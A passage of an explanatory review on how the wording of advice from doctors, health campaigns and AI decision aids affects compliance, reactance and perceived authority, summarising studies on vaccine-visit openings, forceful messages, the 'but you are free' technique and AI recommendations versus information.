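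Doctors sometimes go beyond giving information. *An absence of equipoise*, a study of consultations about breast cancer surgery, describes a surgeon who told a patient that a clear biopsy would make her an excellent candidate for keeping the breast, then added, "That's what you need to have done." In *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment*, clinicians often borrowed authority by presenting their own preference as the view of the team ("we") or of "the guidelines". A doctor who begins a sentence with "According to guidelines" is reporting a fact but also telling the patient which option to take.

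### When a list of options feels like a choice

Toerien and colleagues recorded 223 neurology consultations in Glasgow and Sheffield and afterwards asked both neurologist and patient whether the neurologist had offered a choice. Both gave usable answers for 196 consultations, and in 54% of these both said there had been one. In 19 of the consultations, the neurologist used what the researchers call *option-listing*, which in its full form means signalling that there is a decision to make, listing the alternatives and asking for the patient's view. In 18 of these 19, both neurologist and patient said there had been a choice.

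Those 18 consultations varied a good deal. One young man with epilepsy heard the pros and cons of three drugs, objected to the side effects of one, wondered about the newest and chose the oldest. Another was offered two drugs and didn't know what to say, so his father asked for the neurologist's professional opinion and the family accepted it. A third patient had an unexpected result on a scan. The neurologist listed doing nothing and investigating further as options, then recommended further investigation before the patient could answer.

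In the most lopsided case, the neurologist wanted to record a patient's unexplained "turns" at home and had failed to get her agreement. He then told her she needed to decide. She could let the clinic keep trying to record the turns so it could perhaps treat them, or she could "just soldier on". Toerien and colleagues compare this to an adult asking a child whether they would like to tidy up or go to bed. The patient agreed to the recording and later reported that she had been given a choice. The researchers conclude that listing options may sometimes disguise a doctor's authority instead of reducing it.

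The one patient who reported no choice also had epilepsy. Her neurologist said that trying another drug was up to her, but put the chance of success at a couple of per cent. The patient said she would just have to stick with her situation. Perhaps people feel they have a choice when at least one option looks worthwhile, whoever is guiding the decision. Nineteen consultations are too few to be sure, and the questionnaire asked about the whole visit, so patients may have had some other decision in mind.

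Telling people that a decision is theirs doesn't guarantee neutrality. *It's your choice to make* (Toerien, 2026) found that clinicians sometimes said this to patients as a way of pursuing the option the clinician had recommended. An assistant that adds "but it's your call" to a one-sided answer might give users the same impression of choice.

### Opening a conversation about vaccines

Childhood vaccination is the best-studied case, partly because researchers can count who accepts. For *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits* (2013), Opel, Heritage, Taylor and colleagues videotaped 111 vaccine discussions between parents and 16 clinicians in the Seattle area. They deliberately recruited many vaccine-hesitant parents, who made up half the sample. Two people who didn't know which parents were hesitant coded every discussion turn by turn.

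The coders divided the clinicians' opening lines into two kinds. A *presumptive* opening assumes the child will have the vaccines ("Well, we have to do some shots"). A *participatory* opening leaves the parent more room to decide ("What do you want to do about shots?"). Clinicians raised the subject in 93 of the discussions, using a presumptive opening in 69 and a participatory one in 24. Parents voiced resistance after 26% of the presumptive openings and 83% of the participatory ones.

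Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance*, used the same recordings to see how the visits ended. After a presumptive opening, 90% of parents accepted every recommended vaccine, compared with 17% after a participatory one. But only 64% rated the visit highly after a presumptive opening, compared with 96% after a participatory one. A high rating meant an average of at least 6 out of 7 across 15 questions, on matters such as the doctor's warmth and respect for the parent's decisions. Parents may have gone along with the presumptive opening without liking it, which would fit the idea that it threatened their negative face.

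The gap in acceptance is large, but much of it may not be due to the wording. Clinicians opened with a participatory format for 41% of hesitant parents but only 11% of the others, so parents who were likely to refuse were also more likely to get the softer opening. The participatory openings included "You're still declining shots?", which a clinician would only say to someone who had refused before. After adjustment for hesitancy, the odds of resistance were still 17.5 times higher with a participatory opening, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 253.5, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The link with acceptance also held among parents discussing vaccines with that clinician for the first time, which makes knowledge of past refusals a less likely explanation.

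The two openings differ in information as well as forcefulness. A parent who is asked "What do you want to do about shots?" isn't told that the clinician recommends vaccination. Some parents may have concluded that it was optional, or that the clinician had no strong view. A clinician could say "I'd recommend the shots today, but it's your decision", which gives a view and leaves the choice with the parent. The study didn't examine that combination separately.

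Clinicians' persistence also mattered. When parents resisted, half the clinicians pressed their original recommendation, with remarks such as "He really needs these shots", and 47% of the parents they pressed then agreed. Clinicians who had opened presumptively were more likely to press, so persistence may explain some of the opening's apparent effect.

Agreement of this kind isn't necessarily deference. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* recounts an objection by Leask and colleagues, who argued that presumptive openings promote acquiescence and could reduce vaccination by damaging trust. A parent who still thinks the doctor is wrong may acquiesce only to avoid an argument, and could then cancel the next appointment.

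### What the randomised trials add

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage*, tested similar openings in a randomised trial at 30 clinics in North Carolina. The trial concerned the vaccination of 11- and 12-year-olds against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Ten clinics received an hour's training in announcements, ten received an hour's training in conversations, and ten received none during the trial. To make an announcement, a clinician would say that the child was due for three vaccines, including HPV, and would get them at the end of the visit. To start a conversation, the clinician would talk about the vaccines' health benefits and ask what questions the parent had.

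*Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* (Malo, Hall and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, reports that announcement training raised HPV vaccination coverage by 5%, while conversation training produced no statistically significant gain. The researchers assigned the training at random, so clinicians saving their announcements for willing parents can't explain the announcement result. The two courses differed only in the recommendation strategy, and both taught clinicians to address parents' concerns and then recommend the vaccine. The trial therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of the opening than the Seattle recordings do.

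The trial tested training, which clinicians didn't follow strictly. A month later, clinicians trained in announcements rated how often they used them at 4.0 on a five-point scale, while those trained in conversations rated their use of announcements at 3.3. This overlap probably reduced the difference between the groups. Clinicians also found announcements easier to use and more often said that they saved time. Announcements may therefore have worked partly by changing what busy clinicians did, for example by leading them to bring up the vaccine more often, and not only by making parents more compliant. The researchers didn't report whether parents thought the doctor had more authority.

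A later trial gave a less encouraging result. Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, trained clinicians to open presumptively and, if parents resisted, to switch to motivational interviewing, counselling that draws out people's own reasons for change. The analysis covered 937 children of parents with negative attitudes to vaccines, at 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. By 19 months of age, 22% of the children at the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, against 18% at the other clinics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate improved significantly in Washington, from 17% to 30%, but not in Colorado.

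This result doesn't show that presumptive openings fail. The trial combined two techniques and had less statistical power than planned, and the pandemic prevented researchers from checking on video whether clinicians were following the training. But the result makes it hard to believe that the opening alone explains a gap as large as 90% against 17%. Opel and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the presumptive format by itself for early childhood vaccines. Meanwhile, the format has become common for HPV vaccination. In *Use of presumptive recommendations and other strategies to encourage HPV vaccine uptake*, a national survey of American primary care professionals, 58% said they most often introduce the vaccine this way.

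### What a doctor has that an assistant lacks

A doctor who says "I'll start you on iron" can write the prescription, so the sentence partly describes what the doctor is about to do. An assistant would sound odd saying "I'll start you on an earlier bedtime". It would have to say "you need to go to bed earlier", which tells the user what to do and is more likely to provoke reactance. An assistant with access to the user's email is more like the doctor, because it could carry out a pronouncement such as "I'll let your cousin know you can't make it".

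Doctors are also accountable for their advice and have a licence, a clinic and years of training. A patient who accepts a pronouncement may be relying on all of this, and the wording may add little. Users might grant an assistant less authority for the same sentence, or they might be used to confident advice from experts and respond to the assistant the same way out of habit. Doctors can also base vaccination advice on strong evidence and an official schedule, which an assistant doesn't have when a user asks whether to attend a cousin's wedding.

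Turning a doctor down face to face is awkward, and some patients probably agree to avoid the awkwardness. Users can ignore an assistant or close the window without embarrassment, so they should agree out of politeness less often than patients do. But the assistant misses signals that a doctor would notice. When the patient in the Bactrim example didn't respond at once, the doctor restated the plan as something "we can do". In a typed exchange, the assistant learns of a user's hesitation only if the user mentions it.

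People can act after talking to software that has no medical standing. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, researchers in China gave 1,294 parents two weeks with a chatbot, while 1,377 others received usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. The study compared having the chatbot with not having it, so we can't tell from the result whether the chatbot's phrasing mattered. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%), and a doctor may have persuaded some of them.

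## Experiments on the wording of human and written advice

Parents in the Seattle vaccination recordings resisted less when the clinician assumed that the child would have the shots. Readers of health messages tend to react the other way, and are more annoyed by a leaflet that says they "must" exercise than by one that suggests it. Wording that claims more authority can therefore go with more or less compliance, depending on the setting. Written messages are easier to study than doctors' speech because researchers can choose every word and randomly assign readers to versions. However, most of these experiments compare forceful with gentle advice, and few include permission or plain information.

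### How a message provokes resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, describes a four-step process. Suppose a man who seldom flosses reads in a leaflet that he has to floss every day. He starts with a freedom, because he knows he can skip flossing. The message threatens that freedom, and the threat arouses reactance, a motive to get the freedom back. Finally, he restores it, most directly by flossing even less, which psychologists call a *boomerang effect*. He could also restore it indirectly, by deciding that whoever wrote the leaflet is foolish.

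Being told "you must go" to a cousin's wedding is more likely to annoy someone who has spent a week wondering whether to go than someone who has never thought of missing it. The second person has no freedom for the command to threaten, and may simply agree.

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance itself, so early researchers inferred it from what people did. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen measured it by asking people how angry a message made them and counting their negative thoughts about it, such as counter-arguments. In the best of the four models they tested, anger and negative thoughts were parts of a single reaction. One version of their flossing message included the line "Do it because you have to," while the other had "you may want to try it today."

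Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, ran an online experiment with 955 people and found that the sequence Brehm's theory predicts fitted the data better than the alternatives. They also found that advisers can feel reactance. When someone asked indirectly for advice about a problem the adviser thought that person could control, the adviser tended to feel pressured and gave worse advice.

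The theory suggests one reason authority can work against an adviser. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, people are more likely to feel threatened by a source that has power over them or that they see as an expert. But expertise also gives people a reason to believe the advice, which may be why the evidence is mixed. *Receptive to an authoritative voice*, a study of nutrition information, notes that some early researchers found that people responded worse to sources that seemed more credible, but others have not.

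### How strong the effect is

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with a total of 10,658 participants. Forceful language was associated with a stronger sense of threat, which was associated with anger and negative thoughts. These reactions were associated with less persuasion, but that link was fairly weak, and results varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026) reported on the analysis for the news site PsyPost in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*.

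In a second analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), by Zixi Li and Jingyuan Jolie Shi, forceful language correlated with anger (0.21), negative thoughts (0.17) and overall reactance (0.20) across 33 studies. Persuasion correlated negatively with both anger (−0.23) and negative thoughts (−0.18).

These are modest effects. Suppose half the readers get the forceful version and half get the gentle one, and a researcher then ranks them all by reactance. With a correlation of 0.20, about 58% of the forceful group would be in the more reactant half, against 42% of the gentle group. The effect on persuasion should be smaller still. If anger were the only way that wording affected persuasion, the correlation between the two would be roughly the product of the two links:

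0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

By the same calculation, about 48% of the forceful group would be in the more persuaded half, compared with 52% of the gentle group. This estimate is rough because wording can also affect persuasion in other ways, such as by making the advice clearer.

The link between anger and persuasion may also have another explanation. Researchers randomly assigned the wording but couldn't assign the anger, so people who already hated flossing may have been both angrier about the message and harder to persuade.

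*Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of work by its own researchers Li and Shi, goes beyond these figures by saying that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what the message asks. A negative correlation can't establish that, since all the readers might have moved toward the advice, with the angry ones moving less. Such boomerang effects do sometimes occur. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu in which students drank more alcohol after a forceful message against drinking than after a gentle one.

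Reactance seems to depend on the person and the setting. In a study of COVID-19 vaccination messages that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, readers felt more reactance when the message called vaccination mandatory instead of voluntary, but only if they were generally quick to feel pushed around. According to Hong Kong Baptist University, reactance was also stronger to text than to richer media such as video, and stronger when the message concerned a habit. Both findings are relevant to AI assistants, which mostly reply in text and often advise on diet, sleep and exercise.

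### Which words count as forceful

Ma and colleagues catalogued the wordings that researchers had used. According to Petrova, the forceful versions had imperatives such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader had no choice, while the gentle versions used words such as "could" and "consider". Some researchers also count "should" as forceful. By that standard, "you should take the job" is forceful and "I'd take the job" is probably gentle, though both are recommendations.

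These experiments mostly compare directive wording with mild recommendation. Some of the gentle wordings resemble permission, such as "you may" and "you could" in *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns. But "you may want to try it today", said about flossing, is a mild recommendation to floss. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how people would respond to permission such as "it's okay to skip it".

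Forceful messages are often also rude. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one that says, "Only complete idiots would do drugs." In another experiment, the forceful message about organ donation included the line "Stop the denial!" and told readers they simply had to become donors. The gentle version called this a highly personal decision and didn't explicitly recommend it. If readers of the forceful version were angrier, they could have been reacting to the insult, the order or the recommendation itself. Real campaigns are also unlikely to use such authoritative language, according to the organ donation study.

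Ma and colleagues found that the number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how threatened people felt. The combination of features and the context probably matter more.

Forceful messages also tend to sound more certain. Kalny and Walter (2024), in *Tipping the Scales of Psychological Reactance*, tested the effects of force and certainty separately. In their first experiment, with 274 people, imperative wording made readers angrier and made them feel their freedom was threatened, but wording that left no room for doubt did neither. In their second, with 402 people, openly uncertain wording reduced both reactions.

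This fits the distinction between epistemic authority, which a speaker claims by sounding certain, and deontic authority, which a speaker claims by issuing an imperative. In the first experiment, only the imperative provoked people. An assistant may therefore be able to state a fact with full confidence without annoying the user, as long as it doesn't turn the fact into an order. The second experiment gives some reason to keep the "probably" in "I'd probably skip it", but the pattern needs testing in more than two experiments.

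A prohibition can also provoke more resistance than a positive instruction. "You should drink within the recommended limit" and "you should not drink more than the recommended limit" allow the same amount of alcohol, but people tend to resent the second more and see it as less legitimate, possibly because a prohibition draws attention to what they are losing. A user who hopes to go to the wedding may find "don't go" harder to take than "stay home and send a gift".

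### The case for being direct

Staunton, Alvaro and Rosenberg (2020), in *A case for directives*, argue that advisers should sometimes be forceful, even though this can provoke reactance, because readers need to understand what the message recommends. "You may want to consider more physical activity" could mean that exercise is essential or that it's a nice idea. That ambiguity could be dangerous for someone with diabetes who has to keep to a treatment routine.

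Staunton and colleagues write about mass campaigns, where readers can't ask what a poster meant. An assistant's user can ask "So should I or shouldn't I?" and get a clearer answer, which weakens the case for directives from an assistant. But a user who has misread a mild warning as a formality has no reason to ask.

Staunton and colleagues also distinguish gentle wording from acknowledging that the decision belongs to the reader, two things that many experiments blur. A message can tell people that they are responsible for their own health and also that they really should quit smoking. An assistant could likewise say "It's your decision, but please don't drive after taking these." They call for research comparing forceful and gentle versions of messages that support the reader's autonomy.

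Offering a choice of ways to comply may also help. *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), an online experiment with 814 people, varied the forcefulness of health messages and whether they offered a choice of behaviours, such as wearing sunscreen or protective clothing. Offering the choice reduced reactance, especially when the wording was forceful. Such a message lets readers choose how to protect their skin but doesn't present doing nothing as an option.

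In most of these studies, participants also hadn't asked for the advice. People who ask for advice may be more tolerant of directness. *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics* (Lu, 2026) cites research by Riccioni and colleagues on close relationships, in which people reacted better to advice they had explicitly asked for, however direct it was. In related work, Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants who felt safe and certain showed more reactance to a controlling message than to a supportive one, but those who felt uncertain reacted about equally to both.

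People may be less annoyed by an assistant's "you need to skip this one" than by a forceful leaflet, because they asked the assistant for advice and are usually uncertain. But if uncertainty makes people less likely to notice or mind an order, the users who most need to think for themselves might object least.

### "But you are free to refuse"

People seem more likely to give a stranger money for the bus if the stranger adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse." Psychologists call this the "but you are free" technique. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a popular summary, Carpenter's 2013 review of 42 studies with more than 22,000 people found that the technique doubled the chance that people would agree to a request. The exact words mattered little, and "do not feel obliged" worked as well, but the effect was weaker when the request wasn't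 made face to face.

A more recent review casts doubt on the size of the effect, and perhaps on its existence. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found that the technique increased compliance by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, a medium effect. But only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. This interval is compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as the overall average.

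Fillon and colleagues also estimated that 6% of studies like these, including any unpublished ones, would produce a statistically significant result. If the technique had no effect, about 5% would do so by chance. The published literature therefore probably makes the technique look much more effective than it is.

Health researchers have tried a similar reminder at the end of written messages. In experiments on exercise by Miller and colleagues (2007), a closing passage read, "The choice is yours. You're free to decide for yourself." Staunton and colleagues report that this passage made the message seem less threatening and reduced anger. But Rosenberg and colleagues warn that such postscripts can fail or even backfire if they are very short or if the message was already gentle. Perhaps readers who felt no pressure start to look for it when they are told they are free.

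Someone who reminds people "you are free to refuse" gives up any claim to deontic authority, yet the reminder may make people more likely to comply. If it does, an increase in compliance doesn't necessarily mean that people think the speaker has more authority over them.

Language that respects people's choices can also be used to persuade them, as it was by some of the clinicians Toerien studied. "I'd skip the wedding, but it's your call" may come from an adviser who would be just as happy if the user went, or from one who has learned that adding "it's your call" makes people more receptive to the advice. The user can't tell which from that sentence alone, but the adviser's next response is more informative. If the user says "I think I'll go", the first adviser might help them find a cheap flight, while the second would bring up the cost again.

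Telling people that they are free can be acceptable even if it might persuade them, because it is true and some users may need to hear it. It becomes manipulative when the adviser uses it to lower people's resistance and would drop it if it stopped working.

### Information against recommendation

A gently worded recommendation is still a recommendation, but advisers can also offer other kinds of help. In *What Types of Advice Do Decision-Makers Prefer?* (2010), Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio compared recommending an option, recommending against one, giving information about the options, and helping with the process of deciding. Overall, people responded most favourably to information.

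People probably prefer information partly because it leaves the decision to them. It also gives them more content: "Take the job in Leeds" names one option, while "the Leeds job pays less but has shorter hours" gives two facts that could be useful whichever job they choose. Comparing types of advice therefore partly means comparing amounts of content. Liking information also doesn't mean that people are less influenced by it.

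In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2002), Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical treatment decisions with and without a doctor's recommendation. The recommendations led some of them to decide against the option they would otherwise have preferred.

Patients seem to have deferred to the doctor, whose view outweighed their own preference, but they may instead have weighed the recommendation as evidence. A patient could reasonably think that a doctor who recommends the less attractive treatment knows something the leaflet left out. An experimenter could test this by assuring participants that the doctor had no further information and seeing whether the recommendation still swayed them. The experiment also only compared a recommendation with none, so it doesn't show whether "I'd have the surgery" sways people less than "you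 need the surgery", or whether "it's fine to have the surgery" sways them at all.

### Encouragement and experience on Reddit

Lu also tested the effect of adding encouragement or details of the adviser's background to a piece of advice. In an earlier analysis of 6,621 Reddit comments, Lu had found that advice tended to get more upvotes (clicks of approval) if the writer encouraged the person asking or said something about themselves. In the experiment, 180 people read a parent's post about a family conflict, followed by a reply that included encouragement ("I think you're a great parent"), a description of the adviser's background, both or neither. The rest of the advice was the same.

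Participants then rated the adviser and the advice on seven-point scales. The average ratings included these:

| | Neither | Encouragement | Background | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser is warm | 5.28 | 5.81 | 5.46 | 5.73 |
| Adviser is competent | 5.10 | 5.42 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Advice doesn't impose too much | 5.16 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.33 |
| I would follow the advice | 5.00 | 5.49 | 5.42 | 5.56 |

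Encouragement made the adviser seem significantly warmer, and a personal background made them seem significantly more competent. Wording can therefore raise perceived epistemic authority without changing the recommendation. Neither feature significantly affected whether the advice seemed to impose on the parent, the closest of Lu's questions to deontic authority.

People were significantly more willing to follow the advice when it had both features than when it had neither. Lu suggests that the effects of warmth and competence may add up. The ratings support this only weakly. Advice with encouragement alone scored 5.49 and advice with both features scored 5.56, so one of them may account for most of the effect.

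An assistant can encourage people, but it can't truthfully say that it has raised a teenager. It could say that it has read a great deal about teenagers, but that may not have the same effect.

The upvotes were a poor measure of how useful people found the advice. Of the 180 participants, 147 upvoted it, 56 mainly because they agreed with it, 47 because they thought it valuable and 39 because they liked it. One person who upvoted it called it "comforting but not that helpful". A thumbs-up on an assistant's reply is probably ambiguous in the same way.

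Participants were judging advice to somebody else about a single problem. The statement "I would follow the advice if I were in a similar situation" is easy to agree with, whereas a real parent following the advice would have to start an awkward conversation with their son. Scenarios like this are good for finding out how an adviser comes across, but much less useful for finding out what people would do, or whether they would still feel free to ignore the adviser if the problem were their own.

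### When advice keeps coming

Most of these experiments use one message and measure the response straight away. A person who asks an assistant about meals, money and family may read hundreds of replies in a year, so small effects could build up or wear off. Petrova reports that researchers worry that repeated bossy health messages could turn people against health advice in general.

Reactance theorists have described several ways in which one threat can affect the response to the next. Rosenberg and colleagues outline a proposed "reactive spiral", in which people who are still angry about one message become more sensitive to another. An earlier message can also act as a decoy, because people who have already vented their irritation on it may have less left for the next one. If an assistant told a user to go to bed earlier and then to call their mother, the user might resist the second piece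 of advice more or less than they otherwise would, depending on which process was stronger.

People who repeatedly try and fail to recover a freedom can also stop feeling reactance and accept that they have no control, a state that resembles learned helplessness. This seems unlikely with an assistant that users can ignore or close, but it is easier to imagine if an employer or insurer required people to use one. Those who had given up would then follow its advice without complaint, but not because they trusted it.

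## Experiments comparing AI recommendations with AI information

Experiments on AI decision aids tend to compare a recommendation with information, because a program that predicts an outcome can display either the prediction or what to do about it. Most experiments on health messages instead compare a forceful recommendation with a gentle one. Participants in the AI experiments are often doctors or other professionals making decisions about other people. Their tasks usually have better and worse answers, so researchers can check whether people who follow the AI less also decide better.

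### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight summaries of men having mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

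One group decided without AI. The rest saw output from GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. The researchers had trained one version on 2,000 short example sentences to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. A second version did not have this bias. Some of these participants read a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others read a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

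The table shows how strongly people followed the model. Each figure is the odds that a participant called the police when the model suggested doing so, divided by the odds when the model suggested medical help. A figure of 1 means that the model had no influence.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
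| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Suppose 30% of non-experts would call the police about a man when the model suggested medical help. An odds ratio of 3.82 would raise that share to about 62% when the model suggested the police instead, while an odds ratio of 0.99 would leave it at about 30%.

Participants who read the biased recommendations showed bias, while those who decided alone showed no detectable bias. Among clinicians who read the recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity after reading the biased flags.

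Adam and colleagues conclude that the flags gave people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes. Another possible explanation is that people mostly ignored the flags. Non-experts didn't detectably follow even the unbiased ones. Clinicians did, and Adam and colleagues suggest that they rejected the biased flags because that model's output favored calling the police implausibly often. But the confidence intervals for the unbiased and biased flags overlap (1.04 to 2.38 and 0.57 to 1.33, respectively), so some of the difference may be chance. If people ignore the flags, the model's bias doesn't spread, but accurate warnings can't help protect ambulance crews either. The experiment can't settle which explanation is correct because the researchers counted how often participants called the police, not how often they were right to.

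The conditions also differed in more than wording. When the model suggested medical help, people in the recommendation groups read that they should send it, whereas people in the flag groups saw nothing. The 3.82 therefore comes from comparing two explicit recommendations, and the 0.99 from comparing a flag with no message. If "you should call for medical help" put some people off calling the police, part of the gap between these figures is unrelated to how people interpreted the flag. The recommendation named an action, while the flag named a risk that might be too small to justify that action. A cleaner test would show everyone the same risk assessment and add "so you should call the police" for half of them.

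### Recommendations under time pressure

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that design. It studied the treatment of badly injured children, where doctors have minutes to decide whether a patient needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other practitioners from six American health systems listened to 12 simulated cases. Each case took about 90 seconds to describe, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering.

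In some cases, participants had no AI. In others, a display gathered the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. The researchers planned for a quarter of the recommendations to be wrong.

Mastrianni and colleagues found that the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with AI information and a recommendation as with no AI, a significant improvement. With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. A direct comparison of the two displays didn't establish that adding the recommendation helped (odds ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14).

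Two other findings cast doubt on whether the recommendations produced the improvement. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. The researchers also found no sign that accuracy depended on whether the recommendation was correct. If people had simply been following the recommendations, they should have done noticeably better when the recommendations were right.

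Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations often prompted participants to think again. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". This would explain why correctness mattered so little, but participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of the 203 decisions where a correct recommendation appeared in time.

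Some comments suggest that the recommendations carried a kind of authority. A surgical trainee expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" as a junior doctor, and others worried about legal trouble if they ignored it. Twelve of the 35 participants said they had ignored the recommendations anyway, some because they didn't trust the system and some because they thought it lacked nuance.

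The researchers had also interviewed nine emergency physicians while designing the displays. One complained that a label such as "medium risk" didn't answer the main question, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Patients in primary care seem to do something similar when they treat a doctor's remark about a medicine as advice to take it. People who need to act may look for a recommendation in whatever information they get, so they may read one into an assistant's reply even when it only gives information.

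### Improving on poor advice

A more recent medical experiment concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) began with an AI system that appeared to improve on doctors' decisions across the records of 6,928 patients but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then tested its advice on six complex cases, where the advice was often poor.

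The experiment assigned each of 228 American critical care physicians to one type of AI advice. Some saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis specialists had rated all the possible treatments beforehand, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

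| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

Only the difference between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The recommended treatment did better than no AI (p = 0.077) and than the options to consider (p = 0.14), but either difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any of the three types of advice was better than no AI.

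Still, physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation. To find out how, the researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and looked at plans one step away from the recommended one. A physician might accept the AI's advice on fluids, for example, but change the vasopressors. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of physicians with a recommendation chose one of these adjacent plans, against 25.5% of physicians without AI. When the advice was good, 21.3% did, against 48.7% without AI. Adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away when the advice was poor.

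Some of the bad advice misled the physicians. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and this increase wasn't significantly larger when the advice was good. So some over-reliance probably accompanied the adaptation. The analysis of adjacent plans is more tentative than the main result because the researchers added it after collecting the data.

A physician who adapts advice isn't deferring to it in the strict sense, because they still weigh the recommendation against other evidence. A switch fraction counts only changes to the advisor's exact answer, so a physician who switched to a plan close to the recommended one would count as rejecting the advice. Experiments that offer only two answers can't detect adaptation at all, which may make recommendations look more all-or-nothing than they are.

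The longer lists didn't lead to the same adaptation. Physicians who saw options to consider picked a listed option much more often than physicians without AI, whether the list was good or bad, and some found the opposing suggestions frustrating. Twenty-three of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation was easier to take in and left physicians more attention for the patient.

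All three formats favoured some treatments over others, so none was plain information. The recommendation was also mild. It was worded as "a treatment plan you may want to consider", with an explanation that similar patients who received it had the lowest risk of death. Most of the physicians considered themselves experts on sepsis, so they had the knowledge to improve on a poor suggestion. A user who asks a chatbot about a rash may lack the medical knowledge to adapt its answer.

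None of these experiments measured perceived authority directly. Perhaps the closest evidence is a remark by one physician, who spent longer on a case because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." If this reaction is typical, people can feel that a recommendation has some authority over them and respond by thinking harder. But only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

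### Sensitivity and criterion

People can change how they make decisions while getting about the same number right. Suppose 200 men call the hotline, of whom 100 would turn violent. An operator sends the police to 80 of the violent men and 20 of the others, and so gets 80% of the calls right. After reading some recommendations, the operator sends the police to 88 of the violent men and 31 of the others. Accuracy barely changes, falling to 78.5%, but the operator now misses eight fewer violent men and sends the police to 11 more nonviolent ones.

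*Signal detection theory* separates two things that accuracy runs together. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well someone can tell the two kinds of caller apart. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence of violence they need before they call the police. Both come from the hit rate H (here, the share of violent men to whom the operator sends the police) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless men to whom the operator sends them):

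d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 0.84 and 0.20 becomes −0.84. The operator's initial sensitivity is therefore 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and the criterion is 0, which means the operator doesn't lean either way. With hits at 0.88 and false alarms at 0.31, sensitivity is about 1.67 and the criterion is −0.34. The operator is no better at spotting violence but now needs less evidence of it. Researchers call a negative criterion *liberal* and a positive one *conservative*.

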